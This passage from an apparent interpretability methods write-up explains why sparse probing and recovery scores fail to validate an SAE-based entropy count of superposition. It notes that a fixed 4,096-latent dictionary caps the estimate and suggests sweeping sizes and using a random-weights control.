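Sparse probing also mostly measures the wrong kind of SAE quality for the entropy count. That count depends on how activation is divided among latents, and so on whether each latent fires for one feature and at the right times. Sparse probing scores follow MCC more closely than F1, and a classifier that can use 16 latents may do well even if the SAE has split the concept among all of them. Shuffling the decoder would also leave the entropy count unchanged, so a researcher has to check reconstruction too.

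The audit can't be used to choose a dictionary size, because all 35 planted SAEs had 4,096 latents. Even the ideal SAE, with a perfect MCC and F1, would give a ψ of at most 4,096/768, or 5.3, although the planted data have 21 features per dimension. An SAE can therefore be perfect by both measures of recovery and still lead to an estimate that is too low by a factor of four or more.

Since no score identifies the right SAE, it is safer to compute the count for several dictionary sizes and penalties, discard the SAEs that reconstruct poorly or fail sparse probing, and report the range that remains. It would also be useful to run the control Karvonen and colleagues used, a copy of the network with random weights. If that copy gives a similar count under the same settings, the count is little evidence of what the network has learned. If the remaining SAEs give values of ψ both above and below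 1, the estimate doesn't show whether the layer is in superposition.
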